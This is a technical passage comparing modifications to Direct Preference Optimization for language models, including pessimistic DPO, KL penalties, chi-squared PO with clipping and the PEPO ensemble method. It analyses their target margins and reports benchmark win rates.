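Pessimistic DPO adds γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), a forward KL penalty, to the DPO loss. Fisch and colleagues call this pessimistic because, among the many reward functions that fit the labels almost equally well, the penalty favours those whose optimal policy stays close to the reference. After a certain point, pushing a reward towards infinity barely lowers the DPO loss, so a finite reward that fits nearly as well can have a lower total loss.

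The penalty grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability goes to 0, whereas the DPO loss can fall by at most 0.693 from its starting value. The optimum is therefore finite for every positive γ. (A forward KL penalty couldn't hold out against an infinite reward in the earlier two-answer example, but here it competes with a bounded gain.)

Finite can still mean enormous. The forward KL weights each answer by its reference probability, which for a paragraph of text might be e^(−100). With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the target margin for such a rejected answer is about 1,020. Fisch and colleagues get a more useful number by estimating the penalty on the labelled answers themselves, as if these were a sample from the reference policy. For a fixed probability of the preferred answer, the target is then

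h* = (1/β) · log(β/γ − 1),

or 22 for the same β and γ. This is exactly the target of label smoothing with ε = γ/β.

The same formula follows from Kruzhilov's stopping rule for plain gradient descent, with the tolerance in place of γ. Under this formula, the target margin is widest when β is about 4.6γ, and below that point a smaller β brings the model closer to the reference. Changing γ in proportion to β gives β its usual meaning.

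The full forward KL determines the third answer's probability. Among all policies with a margin of log 10, it is smallest for (0.727, 0.073, 0.2), which keeps the third answer at its reference probability. The estimate from labelled answers, however, always rewards putting more probability on the labelled pair, so it pushes the third answer's probability towards 0. Keeping other answers at their reference probabilities requires samples from the reference policy that include them.

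Even the full penalty only weakly discourages answers that the reference almost never gives. Moving 10% of the probability to an answer whose reference probability is 10^(−10) can add as little as 0.11 to the forward KL, compared with 1.98 to the reverse KL.

Many developers instead add a supervised term that raises the log-probability of a set of good answers. If those answers are sampled from the reference policy, this term is the forward KL again, up to a constant. If they are only the preferred answers in the dataset, the loss still doesn't penalize sending the rejected answer's probability to 0, so the target margin stays infinite at every β. However, the term does rule out optima in which preferred answers have almost no probability.

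*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses the four-answer construction from the previous section to show that a supervised term on reference samples can also fail. The two rare answers whose scores the learner might swap are equally likely under the reference, so the two possible policies have the same average log-probability on reference samples, and the term doesn't favor either one. An average of the two policies would fit the labels equally well and score better on the supervised term, but the learner can't choose it. Existing guarantees for the supervised term assume that the learner can choose such averages, an assumption the paper describes as unrealistic for language models.

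Song and colleagues added a reverse KL penalty to DPO, computed on the model's own samples, so it applies to any answer the model generates. In the three-answer example with a margin of log 10, the penalty is smallest for (0.664, 0.066, 0.269), so policy B is no longer among the best. But the penalty does little to limit the margin on a one-sided pair. In the first section's worked pair, dropping the rejected answer gives a reverse KL of only 0.04.

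Let q be the rejected answer's probability. As q shrinks, the remaining DPO loss is proportional to q^β, while the penalty saved by keeping the answer is proportional to q · log(1/q). If β is below 1, as it usually is, the DPO loss is the larger of the two once q is small enough, so the total loss keeps falling all the way to q = 0 and the margin diverges. If β is 1 or more, the penalty saved is larger, and the optimum keeps some probability on the rejected answer. A guarantee of finite margins therefore can't explain Song and colleagues' lower KL and higher win rate, which most likely came from the restraint on the model's other outputs.

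### What the chi-squared loss gets from clipping

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes χPO, which changes how the loss converts probabilities into rewards. Let z be an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference. DPO uses β · log z as the implicit reward, and χPO uses β · (z + log z). The added z comes from penalising the sum of the chi-squared divergence and the reverse KL in the RLHF objective, instead of the reverse KL alone. The KL term still supplies log z and keeps every answer's probability above 0, which the step from reward to policy requires.

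The extra z penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most about 1 + R_max/β, up to a constant factor, compared with e^(R_max/β) under the KL penalty alone. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000. In the four-answer construction with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, DPO gives the rare, worthless answer 96% of the time, while χPO with the same mistaken reward gives it about 0.5%.

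This does not help with a pair that one answer always wins. As the rejected answer's probability goes to 0, its log z goes to −∞, and the loss would otherwise keep falling for every β. A second modification prevents this by clipping the difference between the two implicit rewards to the range from −2R_max to 2R_max. Once a pair reaches the upper limit, the loss is flat and the pair contributes no gradient.

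This sets a threshold for the margin, but nothing pulls the margin back if other pairs push it past that point. In the two-answer example with R_max = 1, the threshold is 18 at β = 0.1, 1.04 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 10. Clipping ordinary DPO in the same way would give thresholds of 20, 2 and 0.2, so most of the effect on one-sided pairs comes from the clipping.

The clipped loss also doesn't determine the probability of unlabelled answers. In the three-answer example, a fitted reward gap of log 10 still allows a policy very close to B. The paper's guarantee excludes such policies by separately assuming that the implicit rewards of any two answers, labelled or not, differ by at most a fixed amount. At β = 1, the policy close to B has a difference of 12.5, while a limit of 2R_max would be 4.6 if R_max were log 10. The paper suggests clipping because excluding every policy that breaks the limit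 may be difficult in practice, but clipping applies only to the labelled pairs.

The guarantee also weakens as preferences approach certainty, because its bound on the shortfall contains the factor e^(2R_max). A pair with a preference probability of 0.99 requires an R_max of at least 4.6, which makes the factor about 9,800. At 0.999, the factor is about a million. The paper describes this exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

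### Requiring several models to agree

χPO's guarantee assumes that the labelled answers came from the reference policy, but public datasets often contain answers from other models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, drop this assumption. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style model on each. When generating text, it gives an answer a high probability only if all the models do.

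The three-answer example shows how this limits the probability of unlabelled answers. Suppose one model has learned policy A and another policy B. PEPO first rescales each model's probabilities by its average log-ratio on labelled answers from the other parts of the data. If both labelled answers appear there equally often, the rescaled values are (1.265, 0.126, 1.138) for A and (1.265, 0.126, 125) for B. The values match on the two labelled answers, but the third answer is unlabelled and gets the smaller value, 1.138. Taking the smaller value for each answer and normalising therefore gives policy A. If every model had learned B, the combination would also be B, and this could easily happen when the models start from the same weights.

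PEPO also shifts the sigmoid in each model's loss, but a fixed shift doesn't create a finite minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the margin h grows. Margins are finite in the theory because it restricts βh to between −2R_max and 2R_max. β therefore controls the largest allowed margin, 2R_max/β, although the printed pseudocode omits the restriction.

Barla and colleagues prove their guarantee only for tabular policies, and it requires the number of models to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers. For the 10^470 strings of 100 tokens mentioned earlier, that means more than 7,500 models, though their main experiments needed two or three.

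Those experiments compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised term on UltraFeedback, using each method's best epoch. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 were 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO plus the supervised term. For Mistral-7B, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%, in the same order. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined, while PEPO levelled off once L was large enough. This is good evidence that agreement between models reduces over-optimisation, but PEPO also runs several models at generation time, and we can't tell from win rates whether β controlled the margin again.

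### Do finite targets explain the gains?

Fisch and colleagues compared several of these remedies on the length-biased summarisation data from the section on early stopping. They used the same sweep over β, and for IPO they swept τ from 0.01 to 25. Each run started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and made about five passes through the data. They scored each trained policy by its average reward relative to the policy before preference training.

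When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best was usually a version with five reward models, trained on subsets in which longer summaries won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. This version fits the policy to whichever reward model best matches the policy's current margins, and adds a forward KL penalty. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

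The gains from distillation seem to have come more from the reward model itself, or the varied targets it provides, than from the targets being finite. IPO and pessimistic DPO also have finite optima, yet distillation beat IPO, and pessimistic DPO without distillation showed no advantage over the distilled versions. The range of β was also wide enough for DPO to limit its drift within 10,000 steps.

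For the five-model version, Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the misleading feature and built the subsets around it. A developer might not know which feature is misleading. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no gain.

Without a deliberate bias, the differences were small. On Anthropic's Helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the five-model version won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

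The table sets out what each change does to the optimum when a pair has a unanimous label.

| Change to DPO | Finite target margin? | Constrains off-data responses? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Yes, 1/(2τ) | No |
| Label smoothing | Yes, (1/β) · log((1 − ε)/ε) | No |
| Reward distillation | Yes, reward gap divided by β | Only those in the scored pairs |
| Forward KL penalty | Yes, but possibly huge | Yes, with samples from the reference |
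| Supervised term on preferred answers | No | Only by pushing them all down |
| Reverse KL penalty on model samples | Not guaranteed for β below 1 | Yes |
| χPO | A threshold, from clipping | Only with a separate limit on the policy |
| PEPO | Only with a limit on βh | Where the models disagree |
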